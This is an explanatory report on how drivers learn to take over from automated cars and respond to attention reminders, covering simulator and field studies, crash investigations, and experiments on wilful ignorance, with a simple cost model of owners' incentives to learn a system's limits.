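In *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tried to separate the effect of being told about requests from that of experiencing them. They divided drivers in a simulator into four groups, which received no preparation, a description of takeover requests, experience of them, or both. Each driver then faced two takeover situations. Preparation helped more in the first than in the second, presumably because the unprepared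 drivers had by then experienced a request themselves. The unprepared drivers also trusted the system more than the other groups did, both before and after using it.

Preparation matters even though unprepared drivers catch up after a single takeover, because it helped most with the first takeover, which may be the dangerous one on a real road. It also lowered trust, which may concern manufacturers worried about sales.

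Roche, Somieski and Brandenburg (2019), in *Behavioral Changes to Repeated Takeovers in Highly Automated Driving*, studied how drivers' behaviour changed from one takeover to the next, varying the design of the request and whether the driver's other task was visual or auditory. Other researchers often average over such changes. Ansar and Farooq recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in virtual reality and found that drivers with earlier takeover experience were less likely to respond slowly. Their analysis excluded attempts that ended in a crash, so it covers only drivers who took over in time.

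Practice over several days seems to improve control of the car. In an experiment by Large and colleagues, drivers made the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days. The automation drove for about 20 minutes of it, then gave a warning 60 seconds before the handover and a takeover request at 10 seconds.

On the first day, the average driver had not returned to the lane ten seconds after taking over. On the second and third days, returning to the lane took about eight seconds. By the fourth and fifth days, drivers stayed within the lane, though half a metre or more off centre. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator's steering, which the study could not rule out because no comparison group drove the simulator manually all week.

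The drivers also learned to pay less attention. They looked at the road for about a third of the automated part of the journey on Monday, but for less than a fifth on Friday. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, but by the end of the week these drivers knew less about the traffic when a request came, even though they were better at handling the car. In an emergency that needs a lane change, knowing less about the traffic might outweigh the better handling.

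### A training experiment with new drivers

*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports the most detailed recent test of takeover training. They recruited 48 people in China who had held a licence for no more than a year and had never used driver assistance. All of them learned to operate a simulated Level 3 car and received one takeover request in a practice drive. Sixteen of them received no further training.

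Another 16 attended a session about crashes involving automation, the limits of Level 3, the effects of distraction and the driver's responsibilities. The last 16 attended the same session, and then an instructor took them through the steps of a takeover, which they practised four times, with feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

All the drivers then drove with automation while doing arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. Each driver received four takeover requests, prompted by roadworks or dense fog, with six or ten seconds' notice.

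| Compared with no further training | Session only | Session and practice |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.65 s sooner | 0.76 s sooner |
| Takeover | 0.85 s sooner | 0.82 s sooner |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No clear difference | 11 cm less |
| Workload, as rated by drivers from 0 to 20 | No clear difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Time spent looking at the task screen before the request | 15 percentage points less | 23 percentage points less |

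Drivers who had only heard and talked about takeovers were as fast as those who had practiced them. Practice seems to have made the takeover feel easier, and it may have made the steering steadier, although the two trained groups did not clearly differ in steadiness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which training about the driver's responsibility led to shorter takeover times than training about the system's limits.

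The last row suggests that trained drivers may have taken over sooner because they were less absorbed in the tasks on the screen, and not because they had become better at responding. They spent more time looking at the road before the request, and those who had practised also completed fewer of the tasks. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained drivers who were all looking at the screen when the request came.

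It matters which explanation is right. If training works by making people watch the road, they have to give up part of what they paid for in a Level 3 car, and the drivers in Large and colleagues' experiment stopped watching within a week. If it teaches them to recover from distraction, that skill might last longer. Two smaller problems are that the trained groups had more of the instructors' time and attention, and that the experimenter who taught them knew which group each person was in.

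### What a second is worth

When drivers have seven seconds to take over, responding about one second faster on average can greatly reduce how many run out of time, because that number depends on the slowest drivers.

Takeover times do not follow the symmetrical bell curve. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, while a few people take far longer than average. A log-normal distribution has this shape, because it assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Pipkorn and her co-authors used it for the response times of their drivers. If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, their logarithms have these properties:

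Variance: σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

Mean: μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

The share of drivers who take longer than b seconds is then:

P(T > b) = 1 − Φ((ln(b) − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose that drivers take 3 seconds on average to respond to their first takeover request, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their response times follow a lognormal distribution. The logarithms of those times then have a mean (μ) of 0.99 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.47. The logarithm of 7 is 1.95, which is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, so about one driver in 50 has not responded by the end of a seven-second time budget. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the response times would give only 0.4%.

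Now suppose that practice cuts the mean to 2 seconds and the standard deviation to 1 second. Reducing both is reasonable because Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with shorter average times also had much less variation between drivers. The share of drivers who miss the seven-second limit falls to about 0.2%, a drop of about nine-tenths, while the average time falls by a third.

| Time allowed for the first action | Still not responding: mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | Still not responding: mean 2 s, standard deviation 1 s |
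|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 14% |
| 5 s | 9% | 1.5% |
| 7 s | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 0.01% |

The first row of the table matters as much as the third. If drivers need four seconds after their first action to steer safely, a seven-second budget gives them three seconds to act. 41% of first-time drivers and 14% of practised ones take longer than that. Most of them would not crash, but they would have to steer or brake harder.

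These numbers are only illustrative. The table uses the same distribution of response times in every row, but people respond more slowly when they have more time. It also assumes that everyone eventually responds, whereas some drivers fall asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that most experiments leave people who never respond out of their averages. If one driver in 100 never responds, the share missing the seven-second limit becomes 3.1% without practice and 1.2% with it. Practice then prevents only about six in ten of the failures, because it does not help a driver who is asleep.

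### Whether the learning transfers and lasts

Practising with cones may not prepare drivers for a pedestrian, because the two hazards in Azimi and colleagues' experiment led to quite different manoeuvres. Drivers who have only rehearsed steering around a stationary vehicle have practised the easier case, since the vehicle does not change direction.

Some learning seems to carry over to new situations. In Large and colleagues' experiment, drivers met only routine requests until the fourth day, when the request came in bad weather, with an urgent alarm and without the usual 60-second warning. Drivers then kept the car steadier than on any previous day. However, the researchers suspect that the alarm made them concentrate harder, and no drivers met the emergency without having practised, so it is unclear how much the practice contributed. The emergency was also fairly easy, because drivers only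 had to stay in the lane.

Drivers can also apply what they have learned where they shouldn't. In another test-track experiment, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 people take over twice before a simulated roadworks, once after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and once after 14. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, which all of them had practised. After the longer period, four of the 17 still released the buttons too soon and had to try again.

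The researchers suggest that these drivers forgot the procedure while playing a game on a tablet and fell back on the short click that switches off adaptive cruise control in most cars. If so, a habit from one system interfered with their response to another within half an hour of the lesson. Takeover time averaged 2.9 seconds after the short period and 3.5 seconds after the long one, and the failures explain most of the difference. Without the four drivers, the average after the long period falls to 3.1 seconds.

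A design change, such as letting drivers take over by steering or braking, would fix this more easily than training. But each maker chooses its own takeover method, so someone who has mastered one car may struggle in a rental. A control can also be too easy to use, as when drivers accidentally disengage Tesla's automated steering.

There is very little evidence on how long takeover skills last. Wang and colleagues tested their drivers immediately after the training, and Large and colleagues stopped after five consecutive days. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two studies with simulated automation on real roads in which drivers became faster over several rides, but those studies concern learning during regular use. None of these experiments tested trained drivers with an unexpected takeover request after some months without one, which is the situation many owners would face.

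Drivers probably lose some parts of the skill of taking over faster than others. Daily manual driving keeps their steering in practice, but it does not help them recognise a rarely heard chime or remember an unusual button, so they may forget these first. A short reminder in the car before each automated trip could refresh both, but these experiments did not test this.

### Simulators, test tracks and real roads

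Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt, so they may have less reason to hurry, but they also know that something is bound to happen, which may make them respond faster.

Simulators and test tracks give fairly similar takeover times. The drivers in the roadworks experiment took 3.22 seconds on average across both periods of automation. For a time budget of about ten seconds, Zhang and colleagues' results would predict 3.20 seconds, and those of another review 3.75 seconds.

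Drivers may respond faster on public roads, as a 2017 study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That average is a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners respond, because manufacturers' test drivers are presumably trained and employed to watch for problems.

Studies disagree more about how people drive after the takeover. Simulator studies have often found that people steer later and harder after automated driving than after driving themselves. On the test track with the cones, drivers started steering slightly earlier after automated driving, although they then drove about 1 m/s faster and accelerated a little harder. In the test with the balloon car, drivers given the late request steered about 1.2 times as hard as people who had been driving with adaptive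 cruise control. Drivers given the early request steered more gently than either group.

The experiments also differed in the timing of the request, so this does not prove that simulators exaggerate the problem. In most simulator studies the request and the obstacle appear together, so the driver has to find the wheel and avoid a crash at the same time. On the test track, the request came about six seconds or more before the obstacle was fully in view, and most drivers had finished their preparations by then. The papers on both track experiments acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. Repeating the track experiment in a simulator with the same timing could separate them.

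All the participants on the track worked for Volvo, a hidden driver controlled the car during the automated periods, and the only other traffic was a robot-controlled car in front. In the roadworks test, participants had already driven through the same cones twice. These conditions probably made the takeovers easier, apart from any effect of using a real car.

### Requests that come every few minutes

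In most takeover experiments, people receive several requests in an hour or two. The driving assessors received 88 in under ten hours of combined driving, or about one every seven minutes. Wang and colleagues gave each driver a practice request and then four more in a single session. Ninety-two of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people under several conditions. Researchers do this because each extra request provides more data without recruiting another participant.

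It also makes drivers look better than they would be in ordinary use. A participant has just practised, knows that the experiment is about automated driving and expects another request soon. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second faster with repetition and about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request. The two effects may overlap, but both make participants faster than owners. In the example above, an experiment that reported only later takeovers might find that 0.2% of drivers miss the seven-second limit, when the figure for owners facing their first urgent request is closer to 2%.

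Ansar and Farooq tried to correct for this by multiplying their average of 2.63 seconds by 1.35, which gives 3.55 seconds for a request that takes the driver by surprise. They took the factor from an earlier study that applied road-design standards to Level 3 cars and did not measure it in their own drivers. Using the same factor for every response also means assuming that surprise delays drivers in proportion to their normal response times. A surprised driver might instead do nothing for several seconds because they don't know what the chime means.

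Even experiments with a single emergency have this problem. Before the balloon-car test, participants switched the automation on and off several times, first while the car was stationary and then on a short drive. The researchers also told them to be ready for a request at any time, and one came half an hour later.

Owners would still get some practice. A commuter whose car hands back control at the same motorway exit every evening would get hundreds of takeover requests a year, and would keep up the basic routine of putting the phone down and pressing the right buttons. But those requests are predictable and leave plenty of time to respond. The driver may come to expect plenty of time after every request, and so respond without hurrying to an urgent one at the roadworks.

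Better systems would make urgent takeover requests even rarer. Level 3 cars that could handle only slow traffic in good weather often handed back control, which annoyed customers but gave them practice. A car that can handle rain, roadworks and speeds of 130 km/h will need its driver less often, so the driver will have more time between requests to forget what to do.

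## What drivers learn from attention reminders

Drivers at Level 3 may go months without an urgent takeover request, but drivers at Level 2 can get an attention reminder every few miles. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. In 12,161 miles with the system on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Drivers get a lot of practice from these alerts, but they mostly learn about the part of the car that monitors them rather than the part that steers.

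### From a silent message to a lockout

A car cannot detect what its driver is thinking, so it measures something that usually accompanies attention. The 2020 Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied used a sensor to measure turning force on the steering wheel. If the force was too low, the car issued a reminder that could escalate through four stages.

| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
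|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light | Nothing | Keeps driving |
| 2 | The icon in red, and faster flashing | One short tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | The same, with the flashing still faster | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
| 4 | A large red icon in the middle of the display | A continuous tone | Slows down and withdraws automated steering for the rest of the trip |

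Makers start with gentle reminders because a sudden alarm could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. They add sound because a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss a visual message. Slowing the car makes a possible collision less severe and gives drivers who have been ignoring the reminders a reason to respond. Most systems keep steering the car within its lane as it slows, and some cars also call for help.

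The last step, withdrawing the system, is called a lockout. Regular users in an earlier survey found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. They therefore have much more reason to stop a reminder from escalating than to avoid the first message.

### A month with Autopilot

None of the 14 drivers had used a Level 2 system before. They received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own. The researchers coded video of the ten seconds before and after each alert, noting where drivers looked, whether they held the wheel and what else they were doing.

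| Week | Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. The share of all alerts that escalated fell from 4.6% to 0.8% over the same period. First-stage alerts also became about half a second shorter after the first week.

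The share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than they had at the start. The share of time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 percentage points.

The change in where drivers looked is less clear. The share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, while the share spent looking at the car's central screen fell by 8. The share spent looking at the road therefore probably changed little. Drivers may have needed to check the screen more often when they were new to the system.

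First-stage reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a reminder but 56% during it, because they looked at the screen where the message appeared. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%, so by this measure the reminder left drivers no more attentive than before.

About half of the first-stage alerts came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road carefully. The alert would have taught them to move the wheel rather than to pay attention.

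### Safer habits or tolerated inattention

Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating reminders can change drivers' behaviour, at the time and over several weeks. Lockouts became rare, and the driver who had 12 of the 16 lockouts responded faster as the month went on. If drivers learn a monitor's rules this quickly, stricter rules might produce better habits. The researchers suggest reminding drivers earlier and escalating faster, but say this needs testing.

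These results can also mean that drivers learned how long they could neglect the road before anything unpleasant happened. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes drivers who learned the timing of the reminders and continued distracting activities between quick responses. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people developed a sense of this timing after fairly brief use.

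Both readings can be true, since a driver can respond faster to reminders and still neglect the road more often. But drivers could have produced these figures without learning any exact interval. Drivers who had learned to anticipate reminders should have received fewer of them, and these drivers received more. They seem to have waited for the first message before acting, as a Level 3 driver would wait for a takeover request. This is dangerous at Level 2, because the car issues reminders in response to the driver's behaviour, not to hazards ahead.

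By the fourth week, drivers' lapses were shorter but more frequent. Multiplying the estimated alert rates by the average durations gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 minutes in the fourth. It is unclear whether this change made drivers safer. Crash risk grows the longer a driver's attention wanders, but IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

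The fall in escalated alerts is less certain than the rise in first-stage ones, because there were only 72 escalated alerts and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Some drivers had not fully learned even the monitor's rules. All the lockouts came from four drivers, and three of them tried to switch the system back on during the same trip, two within about two seconds, so they may not have seen or understood the message that it was unavailable.

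The study also had no comparison group without reminders. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of getting used to Autopilot and getting used to the car. The figures for hands and eyes cover only the seconds around alerts, so they don't show that drivers let go of the wheel for a third more of each trip.

### Knowing the monitor but not the limits

Drivers learn a monitor's rules easily because the feedback is frequent, immediate and consistent. At the first week's rate, a driver would receive about eight reminders on a 31-mile trip. Even a system that fails once every 1,000 miles would very probably complete the same trip without failing. By the end of the month, the average driver had received 276 reminders but may not have seen the steering fail in any situation that mattered.

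A reminder also contains no information about what the system can do. Suppose the driver approaching the roadworks gets a reminder just before the bend and responds at once. The message disappears and the car continues as before. The driver has learned nothing about whether the steering can follow a lane marked by cones, and might take the absence of further messages as a sign that the car is handling the roadworks.

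Mueller and colleagues did not test what their drivers knew about Autopilot's limits, so the contrast between the two kinds of learning comes from comparing their drivers with those in other studies. In the study by Carney and colleagues, for example, owners of adaptive cruise control learned almost nothing more about its limits after the first month.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

Month-long trials with a different car also found that distraction can grow with use, though less consistently than their headline results suggest. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues studied ten people who borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers found errors in the video coding and recalculated the results. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers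 let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start.

That figure needs context because drivers rarely take both hands off the wheel at the start. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) combined the same group with two later ones in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Their preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), contains the detailed results. In the original group, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% in the first two weeks to 6.2% in the last two, and the odds of letting go rose about tenfold. The 17-fold difference in the preprint is between driving with Pilot Assist and driving without it in the last two weeks.

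The three groups drove different versions of the system because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups. The first update kept the automated steering on in more places. The second made the reminders stronger, with an icon of hands on a wheel, a change from amber to red, and escalating sounds. The table shows how much of the time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

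| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| After the steering update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

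The first two groups were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later more distracted with it. This fits drivers being cautious at first and then trusting the system more. The AAA Foundation reports a similar change in a project that lent people Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. After about six weeks, drivers using the automation paid less attention to driving when the road was undemanding.

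The hours in the last column are a reason for caution. The ten drivers in the second group used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. A couple of long meals eaten while driving could account for much of that. In two of the groups, distraction also rose when drivers used no automation, so some of the change may come from getting used to the car or the cameras.

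The drivers with the strongest reminders were the most distracted, but this doesn't show that the reminders failed. Reagan and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the software from differences in recruitment and training. They recruited this third group for its motorway mileage, and Pilot Assist works best on motorways. They also told this group mainly about the system's benefits, much as Singer and Jenness did with their AutonoDrive group, whereas the first two groups heard about its limits.

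The stronger reminders may still have taught drivers to return their hands to the wheel sooner. When drivers in the last group let go late in the trial, they did so for an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds in the first group. Volvo's representatives considered the shorter periods consistent with the purpose of the updates. But drivers can keep their hands on the wheel while looking elsewhere. The second group almost never let go, yet still spent much of its brief time with Pilot Assist eating, grooming or handling objects.

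### When a camera watches the driver

These studies used cars from model years 2017 and 2020 that monitored drivers through the steering wheel. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to better ensure that drivers pay attention, and it now relies on the cabin camera to monitor them. Where a driver is looking is a closer measure of supervision than steering input, so the camera's reminders should teach drivers a more useful rule.

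There is some evidence that monitoring drivers' glances helps keep them attentive. *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, a research report from the German car industry association, VDA, compared Level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving with systems that require hands on the wheel. Hands-free drivers watched the road about as much or more, and took no longer to step in when the system reached a limit. According to the report, glance monitoring made up for the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel. The association's members sell such systems, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

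In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025) followed 27 drivers over 14 months and 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system that issued escalating alerts. The drivers kept responding quickly and reliably, and showed no sign of growing used to the alerts and ignoring them. This is better evidence on long-term use than a one-month study of 14 people, but prompt responses do not establish that drivers were attentive between alerts. Mueller and colleagues' drivers also responded promptly while taking their hands off the wheel more and more.

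Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that camera monitoring can fail. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed three people. In both crashes, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped traffic, as the lead car did on the Swedish test track. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered.

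Investigators found that the driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked at the infotainment screen, and that Ford's monitoring did not effectively counter these glances. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired and speeding and had probably been using a phone, and the monitoring might not have detected the phone use. The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. The Philadelphia crash had so many causes that it provides little evidence of how much difference better monitoring would have made.

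At the hearing on the crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that drivers using automated systems are much more likely than others to focus on phones or infotainment screens, according to Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026). This does not contradict the German findings, because Homendy was comparing people who use automation with people who don't, while the German researchers compared two kinds of automation.

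IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that in 2024 none of 14 systems met all its requirements for monitoring drivers, which were only one part of the rating, though Ford's came very close. Carmakers disagree about how much cameras help. BMW told Fortune (2024) that its tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the camera for a system that requires hands on the wheel.

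Any weakness in monitoring now affects a lot of driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise users passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is or how the cars responded.

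Even a perfect camera could only teach drivers to look at the road, and nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track were already doing that. Makers can also keep drivers involved by letting them steer slightly within the lane without switching the system off. In a survey of owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people whose cars allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and they had chosen different cars, so the steering design may not explain the difference. Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. An owner who is wrong about this might correct the car's path slightly near the cones and accidentally switch off the automated steering.

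## When a person gains by not learning

An owner who is unsure whether the car allows shared steering could probably find out from the manual in a few minutes. Yet many owners leave such questions unanswered for years, and a sensible person might have several reasons to do so.

Economists call it rational ignorance when a person chooses not to learn something because the answer isn't worth the effort of finding it. For example, a commuter may wonder whether the car's automated steering can handle upcoming roadworks on the way to work, but decide that the answer isn't worth spending half an hour searching a long manual.

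Learning a system's limits may also be unpleasant. Someone who has paid thousands for the system and let it drive the family on holiday may not want to read a list of situations in which it fails. People can avoid facts about their own health in the same way, and *Strategic Ignorance of Health Risk* (Nordström, Thunström and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to calories.

Knowing a system's limits may also bring duties and blame. A commuter who has read that the automated steering fails at roadworks has to put the phone away there. If they crash at roadworks, a lawyer can ask why they did nothing about a danger they knew of, while a commuter who never opened the manual can at least say they didn't know.

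A person may avoid information because getting it takes effort, or because having it would be unpleasant or expose them to blame. Only a person who avoids it for the second kind of reason is wilfully ignorant. If somebody offers to explain the answer in one sentence, a commuter who was saving effort will listen, but one who fears the duty that comes with knowing will still prefer not to hear. A test of what drivers know cannot distinguish between these two people, because both give the same wrong answer.

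### The button that 44% did not press

The standard evidence for wilful ignorance comes from a laboratory game played for small sums of money. Dana, Weber and Kuang designed it in 2007, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes it in detail. One participant, called the dictator, chooses between two options that set how much money the dictator and an anonymous recipient receive. Option A always pays the dictator a dollar more than option B, but its effect on the recipient depends on the version of the game.

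| | Dictator receives | Recipient receives if their interests conflict | Recipient receives if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button for free to find out which one applied. Of these dictators, 44% did not click, and 86% of those non-clickers chose A, which paid them $6. Among the dictators who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25% chose A.

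These figures are hard to explain if people care only about how much each person gets. Someone willing to give up a dollar for the recipient should want to know whether the sacrifice would help. About 26% of dictators acted selfishly with full information, so only about that many should have had no reason to press the button, yet 44% didn't press it.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, in which even the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. In their version, 53% of dictators stayed ignorant.

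### People who paid not to know

A dictator who does not click may simply be lazy or uninterested. Grossman and van der Weele tested this in two experiments in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), a working paper later published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017).

The first experiment, in California, varied whether dictators could look before or after choosing. Of the 39 who could click a button to look first, 54% stayed ignorant. Another 35 had to commit to a choice for each version of the game before they could click, and only 26% of them stayed ignorant. A larger share of this second group wanted the information, even though it could no longer improve their decision. Curiosity was evidently common, and many dictators seem to have suppressed it while the answer could still oblige them to give up a dollar.

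In Frankfurt, the researchers varied the price of looking. The dictator's higher payoff was €10, and everyone had to choose actively whether to look.

| Price | Dictators who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| €0.50 to stay ignorant | 12% (4 of 33) |
| Nothing either way | 31% (11 of 36) |
| €0.50 to look | 75% (24 of 32) |

Laziness cannot easily explain why anyone would pay to know less. But only four people did, and one of them then chose the option with the lower payoff, so that person was not obviously looking for an excuse to be selfish. The true share who would pay could plausibly be from 4% to 28%. The evidence for the last row is firmer. Charging 50 cents for the information more than doubled the share who stayed ignorant, so a small charge kept far more people from looking than a willingness to pay for ignorance did.

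Grossman and van der Weele explain the results with a model of a person who wants money, cares somewhat about others and wants to think well of themselves. Not looking reflects badly on a person, but it is ambiguous, because a fairly decent person might not look either. Looking and then taking the money is much less ambiguous. A moderately generous person who expects to feel obliged to give up the money after looking may therefore prefer not to look.

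Other participants judged dictators in much the same way. On a scale from 1 (very anti-social) to 5 (very social), 31 recipients gave an average of 1.77 to a dictator who knowingly took the extra money at the recipient's expense. They gave 2.55, still below the midpoint, to one who took it without looking.

In these games, the recipients never learned whether the dictator had looked, so the dictators were mainly protecting their opinion of themselves. A driver may also have to answer to a court. Grossman and van der Weele expect other people's judgement to matter more where legal scrutiny is likely, and mention Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its top executives told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting, and later argued at trial that their ignorance of any fraud should clear them.

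### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

Many researchers have since repeated the game. In the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu and colleagues pooled 56 comparisons, covering 6,531 participants. They found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that this lowered the rate of generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 of these studies that used the original kind of game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the share that Dana, Weber and Kuang found. But the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%, and the reviewers cannot fully explain why. They also list experiments that found no effect, including one in Norway, one on donations to charity and two in which participants decided whether to repay another person's trust.

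How often people stay ignorant can depend heavily on what happens if they do nothing. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants stayed ignorant by default. It was much rarer when they had to choose whether to see the information, and rarer still when they saw it unless they declined. Most car owners are in the first situation, since they stay ignorant if they do nothing.

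Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, found that counting everyone who did not look as seeking an excuse greatly overstates the number of people who were. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, they compared the usual game with one in which a third person received the money that would have gone to the dictator. Many people still did not look in the second game, even though they could not gain by being selfish and so did not need an excuse.

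Exley and Kessler calculate from the difference between the two games that concern for one's image accounts for at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance. The rest may come from inattention, confusion, laziness or a dislike of bad news. If their estimate holds for the 45% in Grossman and Hua's review, roughly one participant in ten stayed ignorant to protect their image. This figure is crude because it combines different studies, but it is close to the 12% who paid for ignorance in Frankfurt.

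Wilful ignorance therefore exists, but it explains only a minority of cases where people decline free information, even in a game that researchers designed to provoke it. Information about a car usually takes more than a click to find, so effort probably explains even more of what owners do not know.

### The choice in numbers

A driver who feared blame would have to weigh it against the chance of preventing a crash. A simple model of that choice uses these quantities:

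- q is the probability of a crash over some period, such as a year.
- s is the share of the damage to others for which the driver is liable.
- L is the damage to others if there is a crash.
- H is the cost of the driver's own injury.
- c is the cost of learning, including effort, unpleasantness and any convenience lost by having to watch the road more closely.

The subscript 0 marks a driver who has not learned about the system, and 1 marks a driver who has. Without learning, the driver's expected cost is q₀(s₀L + H). With learning, it is q₁(s₁L + H) + c. The driver gains by learning if:

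q₀(s₀L + H) − q₁(s₁L + H) > c

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that learning cuts the probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.0006, and that a crash does $500,000 of damage to others. Learning then reduces the expected damage to others from $500 to $300. Suppose also that a court would hold an ignorant driver liable for 30% of the damage but an informed driver liable for 60%, because the informed driver knew of the danger. Learning then raises the driver's expected liability from $150 to $180. A driver who would escape unhurt, as when a car hits a pedestrian, is therefore better off not learning, even if learning takes no effort.

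| Driver's share of liability | Driver's own injury | Expected cost without learning | Expected cost after learning, before adding c | Learning pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% if ignorant, 60% if informed | None | $150 | $180 | It never pays |
| 30% if ignorant, 60% if informed | $200,000 | $350 | $300 | $50 |
| 60% either way | None | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| 60% either way | $200,000 | $500 | $300 | $200 |

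Learning reduces the expected damage to others by $200 in every row, and only the driver's reason to learn changes. In the second row, learning also saves the driver an expected $80 in injuries, so it is worthwhile for the driver and others combined if it costs less than $280. But the driver gains only if it costs less than $50. If the cost is between $50 and $280, the driver does better by not learning, although the public does worse.

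If the driver would not be hurt in a crash, learning raises the driver's expected liability when it increases their share by a larger factor than it reduces the probability of a crash. In the example, learning doubles the share, so it would have to cut the risk by more than half to leave the driver better off. It cuts the risk by only 40%. If the driver also faced a possible injury costing $200,000, a cut of more than 30% would be enough, provided learning costs nothing.

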